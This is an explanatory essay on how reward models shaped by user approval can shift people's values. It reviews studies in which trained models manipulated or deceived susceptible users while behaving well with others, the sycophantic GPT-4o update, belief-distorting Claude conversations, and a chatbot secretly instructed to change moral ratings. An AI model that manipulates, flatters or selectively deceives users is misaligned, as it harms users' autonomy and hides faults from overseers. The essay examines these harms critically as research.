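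These toy examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often. They also assume that the developer knows all of a person's possible reward functions and what would have happened without the AI. Real developers know neither, which makes their problem harder.

### What happens when users' approval is the reward?

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models on the approval of simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive susceptible users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. At that rate, a developer who checked 100 random users would have about a 13% chance of finding no susceptible ones among them. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what this kind of reward encourages,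 but not how easily real people can be manipulated or deceived.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

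OpenAI's standard evaluations before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the formal evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to release the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

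OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI didn't publish a test of the ratings signal alone. So the case is good evidence that user approval can hide a fault, but weaker evidence about how much of the fault the ratings caused.

OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but not in a case like Bob's, because a convert can stay satisfied for years.

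Ratings from real conversations support the same conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could lead users to believe something false, adopt a value judgment that wasn't really theirs, or act against their own values. In some, Claude declared a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

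In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, and it sometimes scored the riskier response higher.

The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, so the ratings don't prove that users were worse off. They also acknowledge that people may genuinely want to defer to an assistant. But a few users said they regretted sending messages Claude had written for them, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when Claude wrote the message would not have recorded that regret.

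### Can a conversation change someone's values?

The risk of a model following its own influence depends on whether AI systems can change people's values and how long the changes last. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested this with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants rated the immorality of eight situations on a nine-point scale. In one, a manager promotes a poorly performing relative. They then discussed four of the situations with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings, and the other four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The table shows the average ratings, where higher means more immoral.

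| What the chatbot was trying to do | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the person stricter (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Make the person more lenient (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neither (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The changes lasted at least two weeks. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues conclude that participants didn't notice the influence. This is indirect evidence, since people can notice an attempt to persuade them and still like the persuader. The effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoers was small and inconsistent.

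The results are hard to interpret because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. It argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. Extreme ratings tend to be followed by less extreme ones anyway, because chance contributed to the first rating. The neutral conversations don't check for this well, because their first ratings were near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as an explanation. A more convincing test would include neutral conversations with equally extreme first ratings, or have the chatbot push people away from the middle.

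The chatbot in this experiment also had instructions to persuade, which ordinary assistants usually don't have. The study therefore shows that a developer or a badly chosen reward could change people's values, but not that everyday use is already changing them.

### How a society could get stuck

Value lock-in happens when AI systems keep reinforcing the values of one period or group, so that those values stop changing. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) gives a mathematical model of how this could happen. In the model, $N-1$ people and one AI system all try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person makes noisy observations of it, while the AI learns from everyone's current beliefs and reports a combined belief back to them. People treat this report as independent evidence, but it is partly based on what they told the AI earlier, so they count the same evidence twice.

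Let $\lambda_1$ be how much weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and $\lambda_2$ how much weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group almost surely never settles on the truth if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2 > 1$$

The left side is the factor by which recycled confidence is multiplied each time it passes from people to the AI and back. With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, the factor is 0.25, so old evidence fades and new observations correct the group's errors. With both weights at 0.2, the factor is 4, so recycled confidence grows exponentially while new observations arrive at a constant rate. The group then becomes certain of conclusions that came from its early, partly accidental errors.

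The more people a shared reward model learns from, the less each of them has to trust it for lock-in to occur. With a single user, lock-in requires $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ to exceed 1, so at least one side has to overstate the other's confidence. But trust may fall as groups grow. Qiu and colleagues note that people may give less weight to a poll of five million strangers than to a talk with five friends.

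The model also assumes that there is a true answer to find. This suits factual beliefs better than values, where it may be unclear what would count as an error. But double counting is a problem for values too. If last year's assistant helped to shape this year's labels, and developers treat those labels as fresh evidence of people's values, they will overestimate how firmly people hold them.

The researchers also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played members of the public and another played an authority that summarised their views. On all four controversial topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the simulated people received no new evidence, and language models may defer to an authority more readily than people do.

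Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and various versions of GPT. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Over the year, this variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. They had enough data to study three dates when a new version replaced an old one, and the trend on their main measure turned downwards at all three. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety suggested a decline after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

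Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Messages may have become less varied because people found a few tasks that the chatbot did well, rather than because their values became less varied. The theory is a good reason to watch for lock-in, but the data don't yet show that it is happening.

### Can a model learn the direction of moral change?

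A reward model that only follows today's values helps to keep them in place. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose in *ProgressGym* that AI systems should instead learn how moral beliefs have changed over the centuries and continue that process. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and used it to train 18 versions of Llama 3, a small and a large one for each century from the 13th to the 21st. Each model stands in for the people of its century. The researchers summarise each model's values as 19 numbers, based on its answers to 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews.

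The framework sets three tasks. In Follow, an AI system receives preferences from one century after another and has to match each set. In Predict, it also earns credit for resembling the preferences of later centuries. In Coevolve, the simulated people also learn from the AI, and the AI scores well if their values end up close to those that real history produced.

The simplest method retrains the AI on each new century's preferences. The alternatives extrapolate from how the preference labels changed between past centuries and train on the projected labels. The table shows the best result for each method with DPO, which uses no separate reward model. Higher scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

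| Method | Follow | Predict | Coevolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on each century | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| Simple extrapolation | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Higher-order extrapolation | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

With DPO, extrapolation didn't help on Predict, the task designed to test forecasting. It did better with RLHF, where the higher-order version scored 29.49 on Predict and plain retraining scored at most 23.25. But both figures are below every DPO result for that task. RLHF was also erratic, and some extrapolation runs damaged the model too badly to evaluate. The researchers suggest the reward model's starting biases may be the cause, though they haven't tested this.

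Qiu and colleagues describe these results as exploratory. Almost all the text is in English, and their models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. One likely reason is that Llama 3 was trained on modern text before it was trained on any medieval books. ProgressGym shows how researchers could test a system's ability to track moral change, but it is not yet evidence that any system can forecast it.

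### Why the future isn't always right

Even with perfect forecasts, a model that followed every change in values would follow the harmful ones too. ProgressGym counts a system's values as more advanced the closer they are to those of later centuries. ProgressGym states that it makes no assumption about which direction moral progress takes, but this scoring assumes that later is better. A system built in 1600 would have earned credit for anticipating abolition, but also for anticipating the racial justifications of slavery that spread over the next two centuries, because the score doesn't measure whether a change is an improvement.

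Real forecasts won't be perfect either, since a trend can change suddenly, as American views on same-sex relations did after 1990. Extrapolation also gives power to whoever makes the forecast. They choose the texts, the period and the method, and ordinary people can hardly dispute a claim about what their great-grandchildren will think. If millions of people then use a system trained on the forecast, the forecast may come true because the system persuaded them, and its success would not be evidence that the change was good.

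Supporters of forecasting values can reply that refusing to forecast is also a choice. Slavery once had wide support, and today's annotators probably share some moral errors they can't see. The possibility of such errors is a good reason to use forecasts to choose which questions to ask. If a trend suggests that people will come to object to a common practice, developers can ask a varied group to consider the arguments now. It is a much weaker reason to reward a policy for acting as if the debate were already settled.

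### Who decides which changes are legitimate?

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems must avoid both causing illegitimate changes in people's values and preventing legitimate ones. A frozen reward model risks preventing legitimate changes, while one that follows every change risks causing illegitimate ones. Avoiding both mistakes requires a way to tell the two kinds of change apart, and four tests for this come up most often.

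| Test | Question it asks | Who would apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Would the person endorse the change after calm, informed thought? | The person, or someone who predicts their conclusion |
| Better information | Did the person change their mind because they learned something true? | Fact-checkers and experts on the subject |
| Absence of manipulation | Could the person notice the influence and resist it? | Independent auditors with access to conversations and experiments |
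| Democratic approval | Have the people affected accepted the new standard through a fair procedure? | Legislatures or citizens' assemblies |

Relying on reflection respects people's authority over their own values. Philosophers have often imagined an ideal observer who is calm, impartial and fully informed, but Carroll and colleagues point out that nobody can become one. A developer or AI system that predicts what a person would conclude as an ideal observer gains the same power as a moral forecaster. A more modest option is for developers to ask people again some weeks later, as they could have done with the users who regretted sending messages Claude wrote. This would detect influence that wears off, but not influence as complete as Bob's.

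The test of better information is easier for outsiders to check. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and such a change should pass if the chatbot's facts were right. However, the test misses pressure that involves no falsehood. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A fact-checker could detect the error if an assistant falsely told them the forest was degraded scrubland, but would find nothing wrong if it described the forest accurately and pressed them into ranking economic needs above nature.

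A test for manipulation covers such pressure because it examines how the change came about. Ammann regards a change as illegitimate if it damages the person's ability to intervene in how their own values develop. This criterion can tell Bob and Diana apart even though their scores were identical. Diana knows that her trainer is nudging her and can turn it off, whereas Bob's system exposes him to material he didn't want and leaves him less able to judge it. Auditors still have to decide how much pressure is too much. They would also need to search for susceptible groups, since the models that Williams and Carroll trained behaved well with most people.

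Democratic approval matters most for standards that affect other people, such as how an assistant should treat job applicants. People who object to a decision can campaign against it and later reverse it, which they can't do with a company's private choice of labels. But democratic approval is slow, and a majority can approve of mistreating a minority. Voters may also have formed their views with help from the assistants whose standards they are voting on.

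No single test works for every change, so the right tests depend on whom the change affects. If a user starts to prefer blunt answers, a personalised score can follow that change, as long as nobody manipulated the user into it. A new standard for how the assistant treats other people should have to pass more of the tests, and the company that profits from the assistant shouldn't be the only one to apply them.

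Developers could also check whether a change appears among people who rarely use AI. If heavy users have become more tolerant of flattery and everyone else hasn't, the assistants are a likely cause, although the two groups may differ in other ways. This comparison will get harder as more people use AI. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone, so developers have good reason to soon start recording what people value before AI can influence them.
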